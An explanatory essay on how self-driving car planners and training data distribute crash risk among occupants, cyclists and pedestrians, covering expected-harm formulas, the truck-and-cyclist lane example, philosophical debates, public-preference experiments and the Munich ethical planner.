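# Whose risk counts in self-driving cars: the value choices hidden in objectives and training data

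## How driving software turns costs and data into decisions

A self-driving car is a car that software steers, brakes and accelerates instead of a human driver. Several companies now run such cars as robotaxis, which carry paying passengers, usually with no driver on board. The industry's leader, Waymo, began in 2009 as Google's self-driving project. Its cars had driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver by August 2026, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026).

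On each of those miles the cars passed people, and small changes in a car's distance or speed can move risk from one person to another. For example, a car that moves over to give a cyclist room gets closer to oncoming traffic. Goodall (2016), in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, lists other such decisions, including how closely to follow the vehicle ahead and whether a pedestrian's behaviour should change how much room the car leaves. Human drivers make these decisions by instinct, but in a self-driving car engineers make them in software, sometimes years before a crash in which they matter. The engineers make them through numbers and training examples, which they seldom describe as choices about whose safety counts for how much.

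### One moment on the road

Suppose a robotaxi is driving down a city street at dusk, and a woman is standing between two parked cars. In the classical design, a chain of separate modules determines how the car responds to her. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes this design stage by stage.

Cameras record images, lidar measures distances with laser pulses, and radar tracks how fast things move. The software matches these readings to a stored map to work out where the car is. A perception module then has to detect the woman, by judging that a patch of pixels and laser returns is an object, and classify her, by labeling that object as a pedestrian, cyclist, vehicle or something else. Both results are estimates. Goodall imagines a car that is 90% confident that there is a pedestrian on the sidewalk and 98% certain that its blind spot is clear. The software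 needs a threshold to decide when to act on figures like these. Where engineers set it affects both how often the car brakes unnecessarily and how often it fails to brake for a person. This tradeoff had fatal consequences in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

A prediction module forecasts where everyone will go. Software at Zoox, another robotaxi company, usually forecasts about eight seconds ahead and updates its forecasts every tenth of a second, according to The Robot Report. The woman will most likely stay where she is, but she may step out, and the module assigns a probability to each.

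The planning software, or planner, then chooses the car's path and speed. A common method is to generate many candidate paths and score each with a cost function, a formula that adds up penalties for things like collision risk, lost time and rough braking. The planner picks the path with the lowest cost, a control module converts it into steering and braking commands, and the cycle starts again. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) explain in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* that the reward function used to train software by trial and error is a cost function with the sign reversed, and warn that an outcome missing from the formula has no influence on the result. Similarly, if the perception module misses the woman, the sum includes no penalty for hitting her, because the planner works from labelled objects and forecasts.

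### Where end-to-end models merge the steps

An end-to-end model replaces much of this chain with a single neural network that takes in sensor data and outputs a path or steering commands. Engineers train the whole network together, so an error in the driving leads to adjustments in every layer. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe two phases of training. In the first, the network imitates human drivers. In the second, it practises on rare and dangerous situations, many of them simulated, and receives rewards for outcomes such as wider safety margins and smoother driving. Engineers therefore still choose by hand how much weight each outcome gets, but they apply those weights during training, and nobody can read them from the finished network.

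*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of the field, calls the term "end-to-end" overloaded and applies it to systems that keep a good deal of internal structure. In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov says the term describes how engineers train a network, and a network with several modules can qualify.

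Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing single networks that turn raw sensor data into steering commands, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Waymo told Axios that a purely end-to-end system does not meet its safety standard at the scale it operates. Yet Waymo also trains its own model end to end. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model in which one component fuses the sensor readings, another interprets unusual scenes, and both feed a decoder that predicts what other road users will do and proposes paths. The model still produces explicit objects along the way, which engineers can inspect, and a separate onboard layer checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. Zoox (2026) lists localization, perception, prediction, planning and control as distinct functions, and adds an independent collision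 check with its own perception.

All of these accounts come from the companies themselves, and Axios notes that the industry standards Waymo wants would favour Waymo because of its head start. According to Understanding AI, both camps probably exaggerate the gap, since Wayve's own diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system".

In a modular system, many of the choices about whose risk counts are in weights, thresholds and lists of categories, while in an end-to-end system more of them are in the training examples. In a post quoted in Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, wrote that "self-driving cars are constantly subject to mini-trolley problems" and argued that a network trained on human driving picks up human values. But Nebot and Berrio Perez expect imitation to reproduce "human-style biases" along with human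 skill.

### Expected harm

The trolley problem Elluswamy alludes to is a forced choice of whom to kill. It is a poor model of ordinary driving because, as Goodall argues, it offers two options with certain outcomes. Real risks on the road are small, uncertain and constant. Krügel (2024) points out in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* that even a minimal shift within the lane can lower one road user's chance of a collision while raising another's.

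Expected harm puts a number on such risks. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, define the risk to a person as the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. For person *i*, if the car takes path *u*, and for *n* people together:

$$R_i(u) = p_i(u)\,H_i(u), \qquad R(u) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(u)\,H_i(u)$$

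Here *p* is the probability of a collision and *H* is the harm it would cause, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (the worst possible). *H* comes from a harm model, a formula that predicts injury from factors such as impact speed, the masses involved and whether the person is inside a vehicle. If a path has a 1-in-100,000 chance of hitting a cyclist, and the harm would be 0.5, the cyclist's expected harm is 0.000005. The sum ranks paths by total expected harm, regardless of how that harm is distributed among individuals, which is the source of the dispute over lane position.

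A patent that Google obtained in 2015, and that Goodall discusses, shows the arithmetic at work. A self-driving car has stopped behind a large truck that hides the traffic light. Moving into the left lane would give it a better view, at the price of some new risks:

| Possible bad event | Magnitude | Probability | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large truck hits the car | 5,000 | 0.01% | 0.5 |
| An oncoming vehicle hits the car | 20,000 | 0.01% | 2 |
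| A vehicle in the left lane hits the car from behind | 10,000 | 0.03% | 3 |
| The car hits a pedestrian who runs into the road | 100,000 | 0.001% | 1 |
| The car loses its current camera view | 10 | 10% | 1 |
| The car loses another sensor's current view | 2 | 25% | 0.5 |

The penalties add up to 8, excluding one in the patent that applies only if the car plans to turn right. Goodall stresses that the magnitudes are examples and may never have been used in a real car. Still, any planner of this type needs a set of magnitudes. Under these, hitting a pedestrian is five times as bad as colliding with an oncoming vehicle and as bad as losing the camera view 10,000 times.

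### Learning from an average

Costs are half of the story. The modules that detect people and predict their movements learn from examples, usually by average-loss training: engineers adjust the model until its mean error over all the training examples is small. With *N* examples, and an error ℓ on each, the quantity to minimise is

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \ell_k = \sum_{g} \frac{N_g}{N}\,L_g$$

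The right-hand side is the same average split by group, where *L<sub>g</sub>* is the mean error on group *g* and *N<sub>g</sub>* is the number of examples that show that group. The group's share of the data, *N<sub>g</sub>*/*N*, acts as a weight on its error, even if nobody chose it as one.

Suppose wheelchair users make up 1% of the people in a training set. If the model's error on them doubles from 0.2 to 0.4, the average error rises by only 0.002. An improvement of 0.003 on everybody else more than offsets that, so minimising the average would select a model that is twice as bad at recognising wheelchair users. A small share does not always lead to a large error, since a model can learn much about one group from others that look similar, and engineers can count rare examples several times. But minimising the average does not in itself protect small groups. Nebot and Berrio Perez identify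 poor performance where examples are sparse or absent as the main limit of imitation training.

A group's share of the data can differ from its road exposure, which is how much time or distance it spends where a vehicle could hit it. A fleet that records mostly by day, for example, collects few images of people who walk home from night shifts, however many there are. Companies also over-represent some events on purpose. Waymo's software searches its driving logs for poor behaviour and turns those moments into new training material, and Zoox favours rare and safety-critical events when it replays old drives through new software. A small group may well need this kind of over-representation.

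Matching exposure exactly also has a drawback, as Zoox's safety method shows. The company estimates how often its cars would be in collisions that injure or kill anyone, inside or outside the vehicle, and weights its simulation results by how often the fleet meets each situation. Very rare situations therefore barely affect the estimate, whatever happens to the people in them. Zoox acknowledges this and runs separate tests for rare emergencies, especially those involving vulnerable road users (people without a vehicle body around them, such as pedestrians and cyclists).

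### Implicit value choices and how to find them

An implicit value choice is a tradeoff between people's interests that is built into a system's design without anyone stating it as such. One way to test for it is to change a single weight, threshold, category or dataset, and nothing else, and see whose risk changes. If one person's risk goes up as another's goes down, the setting distributes risk, whatever its name in the code.

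Lowering the magnitude for hitting a pedestrian in the patent's table from 100,000 to 20,000 would reduce the total penalty from 8 to 7.2. If the engineers had valued the better view of the traffic light at 7.5, the car would stay behind the truck under the original number but pull out under the lower one. Pulling out may get its passengers moving sooner, but it would also expose a pedestrian to a 1-in-100,000 chance of being hit.

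In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) built a planner that could count the risk to the car alone, the risk to other road users alone, or the average of both. They ran it through 683 simulated scenarios at junctions, at merges and on a highway, and recorded everyone's risk at each setting. Switching from the car's risk alone to the average raised the car's own risk by 7.5 to 8.7% and cut that of each other road user by 8.4 to 22.3%. Counting only other people's risk produced the highest total risk, because it raised the car's own risk so much. The simulated road users did not react to the car, and the researchers set by hand how well those road users could anticipate its movements, so the direction of these changes is more reliable than the percentages.

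Outsiders can rarely run the test on a commercial robotaxi because they cannot alter its software. They have to compare how different groups fare under the settings the company chose. This is weaker evidence because the groups may also differ in where and when they encounter the cars.

Even a clear result does not show why a group faces more risk, and people debating fairness in driving software tend to confuse three explanations. First, someone may have intended to disfavour the group. Proving this takes evidence about people, such as documents or testimony, which crash rates cannot provide. Second, the cost function may give the group a lower weight, as it does when a planner counts only the danger to its own passengers. Anyone with access to the code can check this. Third, even if all the weights are equal, the system may make more errors about the group, either by failing to detect its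 members or by misjudging where they will go.

Low weights and errors can lead to the same driving behavior. If the detector misses a pedestrian, she enters the sum with a collision probability of zero, and the planner picks the same path it would pick if her safety had a weight of zero. The two problems need different fixes, because raising the weight on pedestrians doesn't help someone the detector misses.

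Goodall describes a case in which none of the three explanations applies. Engineers might program a car to keep a longer gap behind vehicles that do unusual damage in a crash, which tend to be heavy. The engineers want to reduce harm, they count all lives equally, and the sensors work. Over time, a disproportionate number of the car's collisions could still involve smaller, cheaper cars, whose owners may well be poorer. Goodall does not call the practice unethical, but he thinks its designers owe a moral justification.

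## Choosing a lane position between a truck and a cyclist

A self-driving car carrying one person is in a wide lane, with a heavy truck on its left and a cyclist on its right. It can keep closer to one or the other. The table gives invented figures for each person's expected harm, in units of one ten-millionth. It leaves out the truck driver, whom the car can hardly hurt.

| Position in the lane | Occupant | Cyclist | Total | Cyclist's share |
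|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the truck | 2 | 5 | 7 | 71% |
| Near the cyclist | 0.5 | 6 | 6.5 | 92% |

A planner that minimises total expected harm moves toward the cyclist, because this lowers the occupant's risk by 1.5 units and raises the cyclist's by only 1. The cyclist already faced most of the risk, and the move adds to it even though the code weights both people equally.

If the engineers multiply the cyclist's harm by a weight *w*, the totals become 2 + 5*w* near the truck and 0.5 + 6*w* near the cyclist, which are equal when *w* is 1.5. At any higher weight, the car stays near the truck. With a weight of 2, for instance, the totals are 12 and 12.5. Where this car should drive therefore depends on whether a cyclist's harm should count more than 1.5 times as much as an occupant's.

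A planner that minimized only its own occupant's risk would also move toward the cyclist, so a bystander could not tell it from one that counts everyone's risk equally. In simulations by Tolksdorf and colleagues, however, counting other people's risk shifted risk onto the car. Whether adding up everyone's risk shifts it onto the car or onto others depends on the figures used.

A patent Google obtained in 2014 describes a similar situation, in which a self-driving car is between a large truck and a small car on a freeway. The self-driving car could make itself safer by moving away from the truck and closer to the small car. The patent also covers the opposite policy of giving vulnerable road users more room.

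### A trolley problem spread over millions of trips

The total expected harm on any single pass in the example is less than one in a million, and few people would call the choice a dilemma. But suppose a fleet makes 100 million such passes and all the harm consists of deaths. About 20 occupants and 50 cyclists die if the cars keep near the truck, compared with about 5 occupants and 60 cyclists if they keep near the cyclists. Whoever sets the lane position chooses between these outcomes without knowing who the victims will be.

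Choosing a lane position is the statistical version of the trolley problem described by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2019) in *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care*. They begin with the common view that self-driving cars only need to save lives by avoiding crashes. A car built on that view has no way to choose between kinds of harm when every path is likely to end in casualties. Over enough trips, some casualties are practically certain, even if no single trip forces a choice.

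The bull bar in the title is a rigid metal frame on the front of a vehicle. It protects the vehicle but makes a collision worse for a pedestrian. Drivers who fit one do not choose whom it will injure, and it may be impossible to say whether the bar made the difference in a particular crash. But over many crashes, it shifts injuries from the people inside the vehicle to the people outside. A lane-position setting can shift injuries in the same way, and it is harder to see. In *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, Goodall (2014) warned that a manufacturer could hide a bias toward its cars' passengers in a neural network, and that only long-term crash trends would reveal it.

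In *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, Keeling (2019) rejects four arguments that trolley cases have little to do with real traffic, including the argument that such cases will not happen. The statistical version avoids that objection because it arises from ordinary driving by a large fleet.

### The helmet problem

The figures in the table would come from a harm model, and a more accurate model can produce a distribution of risk that seems less fair. Goodall imagines a car in an unavoidable crash that can hit either a motorcyclist with a helmet or one without. A helmet reduces injury, so a car that minimises harm hits the rider who wears one. For the same reason, it would hit the car with the better safety rating if it had to hit one of two cars, so people who paid for protection would be more likely to be hit.

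In everyday driving the effect is milder. Suppose a helmet cuts the harm of a crash by 40%, and a car that recognises helmets drives slightly closer to the people who wear them, which raises their chance of a collision by 10%. The rider's expected harm is then 0.6 × 1.1, or 66% of what it would be without the helmet. The helmet is still worth wearing, but it now reduces expected harm by 34% instead of 40%, because the car has moved closer to the rider to make someone else safer.

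A harm model could take into account more than helmets. Goodall cites safety researcher Leonard Evans's analysis of fatal American crashes, which found that if two drivers collide, a woman is 28% more likely to die than a man of similar age, a 70-year-old is three times as likely to die as a 20-year-old, and a drunk driver is twice as likely to die as a sober one. A car that could recognise these traits and used them to minimise harm would steer toward men, the young and the sober. Goodall expects many people to find this disturbing, and a German government commission has rejected weighing people by traits such as age and sex.

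Engineers could make the model ignore helmets and give every motorcyclist the same harm value. This would make the total harm somewhat higher, because the car would no longer leave extra room for the riders it would hurt most. Engineers would also need a reason to ignore helmets while still distinguishing a cyclist from someone inside a car, since that is also a difference in protection. One possible reason is the effect on incentives. *Coping with Moral Dilemmas in German Criminal Law Theory and Justice* (2023) notes that a cyclist without a helmet needs more protection, but that sparing such cyclists might encourage people to go without. Giving all cyclists more room avoids this problem because they get the same room whether or not they wear a helmet.

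A plain sum already partly accounts for the cyclist's vulnerability. If a collision hurt her only half as badly, her figures in the table would be 2.5 and 3, and the case for moving toward her would be stronger. Anyone who thinks she deserves more protection than the plain sum gives her has to argue for something beyond this.

### The argument for the lowest total

The case for minimising total expected harm has four premises:

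1. Every position in the lane puts some risk on somebody, and the car has to take one of them.
2. A given amount of expected harm is equally bad whoever bears it.
3. Harms to different people add up, and a lower total is better than a higher one, whatever each person's share.
4. If no rights or special claims are at stake, engineers should program the car to bring about the better expected result.

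These premises imply that the car should drive near the cyclist. The first premise is hard to deny, since even a car that stops risks being hit from behind. The second has wide appeal because rejecting it seems to imply that some lives matter less. Most critics reject the idea that harms simply add up, or they think the cyclist does have a special claim.

A person can sensibly accept a small loss for a larger gain to themselves. But when a car moves away from the truck and toward the cyclist, its occupant benefits at the cyclist's expense, and nobody compensates her. Many philosophers therefore appeal to the separateness of persons and deny that a large enough sum of benefits to some people always justifies a harm to another. In *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, Kauppinen gives the example of a driver who must either risk permanently damaging a cyclist's arm or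 set off a rockslide that will crush a thousand parked cars. Kauppinen would set off the rockslide, and proposes counting only harms serious enough to be weighed against the gravest one at stake.

That rule would stop a planner from adding up thousands of small delays until they outweighed a cyclist's life. It does little to resolve the truck example, which weighs one person against another when both face the same kind of harm. Someone who refuses to add up harms across people could instead compare the two people's claims directly, much as the philosopher T. M. Scanlon judges a moral rule by the objections that individuals could raise to it. But the answer depends on how one measures an objection, which the separateness of persons does not settle. Measured by change in risk, the occupant's claim is stronger, because the occupant would gain more from the move (1.5) than the cyclist would lose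 (1). The cyclist has the stronger complaint if the measure is the level of risk each person ends up with, because she would be at 6 while the occupant would never be above 2.

Counting people's harm equally is different from giving them equal safety. Berkey argues in *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic* that carmakers should spread the risks of the road as equally as possible unless they have a morally compelling reason not to. A car could achieve strict equality by raising its occupant's risk to match the cyclist's, which would help nobody. Berkey avoids this by giving priority to reducing injuries and deaths. That priority would seem to favor moving toward the cyclist, but Berkey thinks pedestrians and cyclists may be owed a smaller share of the risk because they bring so little danger to the road.

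**Who creates the danger.** Kauppinen develops this last idea most fully. In one of his cases, three men race home from a party and jump over a wall into the path of a truck. The driver can avoid them only by steering onto a footpath, where a man is walking back to work. Minimising harm would mean hitting the man on the footpath to save the other three. Kauppinen thinks that would be wrong, because the three recklessly created the danger and he had no part in it.

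Kauppinen extends the argument to careful users of self-driving cars. They know that cars sometimes endanger others, and they chose to travel in one although they had reasonable alternatives. In his view, this makes them liable to some degree, meaning that they have lost part of their claim to be spared the resulting harm, though they deserve no blame. A programmer, as a neutral third party, should direct the larger share of an unavoidable risk toward the person who is liable. Since a careful user's liability is low, Kauppinen suggests that the car might choose at random, with perhaps an 80% chance of endangering its user and a 20% chance of endangering the bystander. Neither position in the truck example comes close to that split, since the cyclist bears 71% of the risk even when the car keeps away from her.

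Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2015), in *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, disagree, arguing that a user whose car crashes acted no differently from other users and was simply unlucky. Kauppinen replies that bad luck removes blame but does not change whose choice created the danger.

A more practical difficulty is that a car would have to judge who had behaved recklessly, which Kauppinen thinks present and near-future systems cannot do. A standing preference for people outside the car does not require this judgement. *Ethical Decision-Making for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2024) draws on Berkey and Kauppinen to support cars that take on more risk than pedestrians and cyclists do, and proposes a simple division between people inside the vehicle and people outside it.

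The principle only partly fits the truck example. Kauppinen writes about accidents that have become inevitable, but a car sets its lane position long before that point. His reasoning about choosing a dangerous activity seems to apply here too, but much of the danger to the occupant comes from the truck. If risk should follow responsibility, the truck driver should bear some of it, but he or she bears almost none whatever lane position the car takes.

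**Consent and benefit.** The occupant chose the trip and benefits from it. The cyclist gains nothing from it and was not asked. One reply is that she also chose to use a busy road, and that she benefits from motor traffic whenever she has a parcel delivered. Another is that the occupant agreed to a ride and probably never heard of the lane-position setting. Choice also counts for less when people have few options. Berkey argues that people who cannot afford a self-driving car cannot fairly be told to accept more risk for driving an ordinary one. The same point applies to a robotaxi passenger who cannot walk far or cycle.

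### Does everyone gain in advance?

The best defence of summing tries to answer these objections by appealing to each person's own interests. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin argue that whether a safety measure is in someone's interest depends on the risks when the decision is made, not on who is later hurt. Telling a friend to fly because it is safer than going by boat is good advice even if the plane crashes. Berkey adds that people generally cannot predict which position they will occupy in a future conflict on the road, so a policy that minimises total harm tends to even out their risks in advance. If the policy lowers everyone's risk, it does not sacrifice anyone for the sake of others.

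This works for people who switch between cycling and riding in cars often enough. Someone who is the cyclist in half of these encounters and the occupant in the other half has an average risk of 3.5 units if cars keep near the truck and 3.25 if they keep near the cyclist. Keeping near the cyclist lowers the average risk for anyone who is the cyclist in fewer than 60% of the encounters. For someone who always cycles, it raises the risk from 5 to 6, and they are never an occupant whose lower risk would offset the increase.

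Berkey recognises such exceptions, including a person who regularly uses a road in the direction that the policy makes more dangerous, but expects them to be unusual. That seems optimistic for cyclists and pedestrians, since many people never ride in a robotaxi and some cannot afford to.

A defender of the sum can respond by comparing self-driving cars with human drivers. If human drivers would expose the cyclist to 8 units, she is better off with self-driving cars even at 6. Berkey considers a similar defence of cars that favour their own occupants. He agrees that an unequal improvement for everyone would be better than none, but sees no compelling reason to think that those are the only options. The truck example has a third option, because the same car could also leave the cyclist at 5.

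Because of cases like this, Koopman and Widen want self-driving cars not only to achieve a lower overall risk than comparable human driving, but also to avoid transferring risk onto vulnerable groups. A fleet that had moved toward cyclists could meet the first requirement and still fail the second by putting cyclists at greater risk.

### What people choose

None of these arguments establishes how much weight the cyclist's risk should get. Some engineers, including a group in Munich, build fairness into the formula. Another approach is to ask the public.

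Krügel and Matthias Uhl ran an online experiment in Germany. Participants saw a yellow self-driving car between two other road users and could move it left or right in 99 small steps. They read that a collision was very unlikely but would kill everyone involved, and that driving closer to either road user made a collision with them more likely. Red bars showed the chance of hitting each one, and the overall chance was lowest in the exact middle.

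The researchers varied how many people sat in the neighbouring cars, whether the neighbour on the right was a cyclist, and whether participants had to imagine themselves inside the yellow car. Of 4,104 people, 1,807 answered both comprehension questions correctly, and only they continued. Each judged a single scene.

When each neighbouring car held one person, participants left the self-driving car almost exactly in the middle. When one neighbouring car held more people, they moved the self-driving car away from it and closer to the other. If the self-driving car was empty and the less occupied neighbour held one person, each extra passenger in the fuller car shifted the self-driving car by about 2.3 steps, so it moved roughly nine steps when the fuller car held five people. Participants accepted a higher chance of a crash in return for fewer deaths if one happened.

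Minimising expected deaths also requires a move away from the fuller car, so participants moved in the right direction. Whether they moved the right distance depends on how quickly the chance of a collision rises as the car gets closer to a neighbour. If it doubled with every eight steps, nine steps would be almost exactly right for five people against one. If it doubled with every four steps, about half that distance would be enough. Participants judged by eye from the bars, so their answers show that they took severity into account, but not whether they gave it as much weight as minimising expected deaths requires.

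Participants behaved much the same when they imagined being in the car themselves, although leaving the middle raised their own chance of dying. By contrast, in the six studies in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff, 2016), people approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers for the greater good, but preferred to ride in cars that protected passengers at all costs. To check whether people had misunderstood the risk in their own study, Krügel and Uhl asked 51 returning participants to put the car where they themselves would be safest. On average, they chose the exact middle.

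This may be because people find a small extra risk easier to accept than certain death. It is also easy to be generous in a survey, where nobody bears the risk.

The scenes with a cyclist come closest to the truck example. When the car held one person, participants gave the cyclist slightly more room, but the difference could have been due to chance. For each extra passenger in the car, they moved about 1.8 steps toward the cyclist. A collision would have killed the cyclist and the car's passengers alike, so greater vulnerability could not explain any favour to the cyclist. The researchers suggest that favouring the cyclist might still be fair because cyclists endanger others less.

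The larger study, *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving* (Krügel and Uhl, 2025), compared preferences about sharing risk among almost 11,000 people in eight countries with different cultures. It found no country where people gave cyclists more protection than their greater vulnerability would justify. In every country, the vast majority weighed the chance of an accident against its severity instead of only minimising the chance, and the balance they struck hardly differed between countries. The conflict between the car people approve of and the car they want to ride in disappeared in all eight.

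People seem to agree more readily about small risks than about whom a car should spare in an unavoidable crash. The Moral Machine experiment of 2018 collected almost 40 million judgements about such crashes. Krügel recounts that countries fell into three clusters, which differed in how strongly they favoured, for example, the young over the old.

The result is awkward for Berkey and Kauppinen, who think cyclists deserve extra consideration because they create less danger. If the public gives cyclists credit only for being easier to hurt, its view is closer to the plain sum, which in the truck example moves the car toward the cyclist. But people in the task only positioned a car between two neighbours. They weren't asked to consider who created the danger, and might answer differently if they were.

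Krügel argues that citizens should have a say in which distributions of risk are acceptable, because they are the ones on the road. Krügel and Uhl go further and suggest that software trained on the judgements of a representative sample could express a kind of collective consent. Critics whom Krügel cites object that surveys collect preferences without the reasons behind them, that these preferences may be prejudiced, and that people may change their minds after living with self-driving cars.

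Consent is a further problem because, even if an average shows that most people would accept a policy, the cyclist who bears the extra risk may not be one of them. In the German sample, 93% had a driving licence and 78% drove at least twice a week, so most of the judgements came from people who could expect to benefit at least some of the time. The researchers found no sign that people without a licence placed the car differently, but the sample included only about 125 of them, spread over 29 scenes, five of which included a cyclist.

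## The Munich planner that writes risk sharing into its costs

Engineers at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) have turned the dispute over lane position into a formula. Geisslinger and colleagues published their planner in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in February 2023, and TUM (2023) presented it as the first algorithm to incorporate the 20 ethics recommendations of a European Commission expert group. The planner counts everyone's expected harm, adds penalties for unequal risks and for the worst injury that could occur, and gives less weight to people who caused the danger. Because each of these tradeoffs is a term in an equation, outsiders can work out its effects, including some that the designers probably did not want.

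### From candidate paths to a risk for each person

Ten times a second, the planner generates candidate paths for the next two seconds by combining different positions across the road with different target speeds. In his doctoral dissertation, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger (2024) found that looking further ahead took more computing time without a significant improvement. A neural network forecasts every other road user's position as a bell-shaped spread of probabilities around the most likely point. The planner calculates the probability of a collision from how much that spread overlaps the car's planned position.

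It then needs the harm. For a collision between A and B, it estimates how abruptly A's speed would change:

$$\Delta v_A = v_{\text{rel}}\cdot\frac{m_B}{m_A+m_B}, \qquad v_{\text{rel}} = \sqrt{(v_A-v_B\cos\alpha)^2+(v_B\sin\alpha)^2}$$

Here *m* is mass, *v* is speed, α is the angle between the two directions of travel, and *v*<sub>rel</sub> is the speed of one party relative to the other. The fraction means that the lighter party's speed changes more. If a 1,500 kg car hits a standing 75 kg pedestrian at 10 metres per second, the pedestrian's speed changes by 9.5 metres per second and the car's by 0.5.

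An S-shaped logistic curve converts this change into harm:

$$H = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,c_0-c_1\Delta v-c_{\text{area}}}}$$

The team fitted the constants to American crash reports, separately for people with and without a vehicle around them. For people in vehicles, *c*<sub>area</sub> depends on which part of the vehicle takes the impact. *H* is the probability of an injury of level 3 or higher on a standard medical scale that runs from minor to unsurvivable. The team chose not to rank death against lifelong disability, so a crash certain to cause a serious but survivable injury scores 1, the same as a crash certain to kill.

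The model leaves out age, sex and damage to property, but the data still introduced a bias. Impacts on the driver's side looked worse than identical impacts on the other side because the driver's seat is occupied more often. Those figures would have favored steering toward the passenger side of other cars. The team removed the difference by treating both sides alike.

Each person's risk changes along a path, and the planner uses the highest value in the two seconds as that person's risk for the whole path.

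### A limit on risk

Before weighing different people's risks, the planner sorts the paths into four levels: those the car physically cannot follow, those that lead to a collision, those that exceed a maximum acceptable risk, and valid ones. It then chooses only from the best level available, balancing risk against progress and comfort if there are valid paths and comparing paths on risk alone if there are not.

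Geisslinger demonstrates the limit on a rural road, where the car is behind a slow scooter and trucks are approaching in the other lane. Without a limit, the car overtakes because the penalty for driving below its target speed outweighs the risk. With a limit of one ten-millionth, it stays behind the scooter, even though it has no rule about overtaking. A weighted sum alone would let the car take a large risk to avoid a long delay, and the limit prevents this. A follow-up paper, *Maximum acceptable risk as criterion for decision making* (2023), tries to derive an acceptable level of risk by comparing self-driving cars with other kinds of transport.

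### Equality, and how to count the people

Among the valid paths, the planner picks the one with the lowest cost. The part of the cost that deals with risk has four terms:

$$J_{\text{risk}} = w_T J_T + w_E J_E + w_M J_M - \frac{w_T}{n}\,J_R$$

$$J_T = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} R_i \qquad J_E = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\left|R_i-R_j\right|$$

$$J_M = \left(\max_i H_i\right)^{\gamma} \qquad J_R = \sum_{i} r_i R_i$$

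*J<sub>T</sub>* is total risk divided by the number of risks, *J<sub>E</sub>* is the average gap between two risks, *J<sub>M</sub>* depends on the worst possible harm, and *J<sub>R</sub>* discounts the risk to people who are responsible for the danger. Each *w* is a weight. In the preprint's formula, *J<sub>T</sub>* appears again as the last term, where it would cancel the first. The surrounding text shows that the last term should be *J<sub>R</sub>*, as it is in Geisslinger's dissertation.

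The preprint gives all the terms equal weight, but only as an example. For the dissertation, Geisslinger asked online volunteers nine questions, each offering two ways of distributing probability and harm between two anonymous people. The 247 participants' answers gave average weights of 0.53 to total risk, 0.35 to worst harm and 0.12 to equality. Four in five participants were men, most were German, and few were over 40. Geisslinger calls the average a compromise, since no one had to agree to it.

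In the truck-and-cyclist example, the equality term reverses the planner's choice. The table shows the first two terms, weighted equally, for the same invented figures and adds a third position even closer to the truck.

| Position in the lane | Occupant | Cyclist | Average risk | Gap | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the truck | 2 | 5 | 3.5 | 3 | 6.5 |
| Near the cyclist | 0.5 | 6 | 3.25 | 5.5 | 8.75 |
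| Almost touching the truck | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

When the planner's costs include the gap, the car stays near the truck, and would even if equality had just over a tenth of the weight of total risk.

The third row has the lowest cost, although it only raises the occupant's risk and makes the cyclist no safer. Philosophers call this levelling down. Raising the safest person's risk lowers the cost whenever the formula's weight on equality is more than half its weight on total risk. This is true of the preprint's equal weights but not of the survey's weights. Geisslinger recognises the danger in an extreme case, where a planner using only the equality term would choose certain maximum harm to two people over a slight risk to one of them. He relies on the other terms to prevent this, but whether they do depends on the weights.

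The real planner also counts risks differently from the table. It can predict all of the car's possible collisions, but for other road users it can predict only collisions with the car. Adding up the car's risks would therefore make it look worse off than it is. Geisslinger instead lists two risks for each possible collision, one for each party, and compares them all. The truck example then has four entries, because it also includes the truck driver's risk and the occupant's risk from hitting a bicycle, both of which are close to zero.

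With equal weights and four entries, the car still stays near the truck, but narrowly, at a cost of 4.58 against 4.71. With the survey's weights, it moves toward the cyclist, at 1.23 against 1.27. The same weights would have kept it near the truck if the list had only two entries, so adding two entries for people in almost no danger reduces the room the cyclist gets.

### The worst harm, however unlikely

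Maximin usually means choosing the option whose worst-off person fares best. Applied to the risks in the table, it would rule out the position near the cyclist, where the highest risk is 6 instead of 5. The Munich version is based on the severity of harm, regardless of its probability. It varies little with lane position, because a cyclist hit at a given speed suffers about the same injury wherever the car was in its lane. It depends mainly on speed, and Geisslinger found that it correlates with the planner's speed costs.

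The maximin term ignores probability, which can lead to odd choices. In one of Geisslinger's examples, it gives a lower cost to certain harms of 0.6 and 0.5 for two people than to a 50% chance of harm 1 for each, although the second option has the lower expected harm. The problem is larger on the road, where collision probabilities are tiny. The car's own average risk in his simulations was about 0.00003. A possible harm of 0.5 would be more than 10,000 times as large, so the maximin term would far outweigh the other terms.

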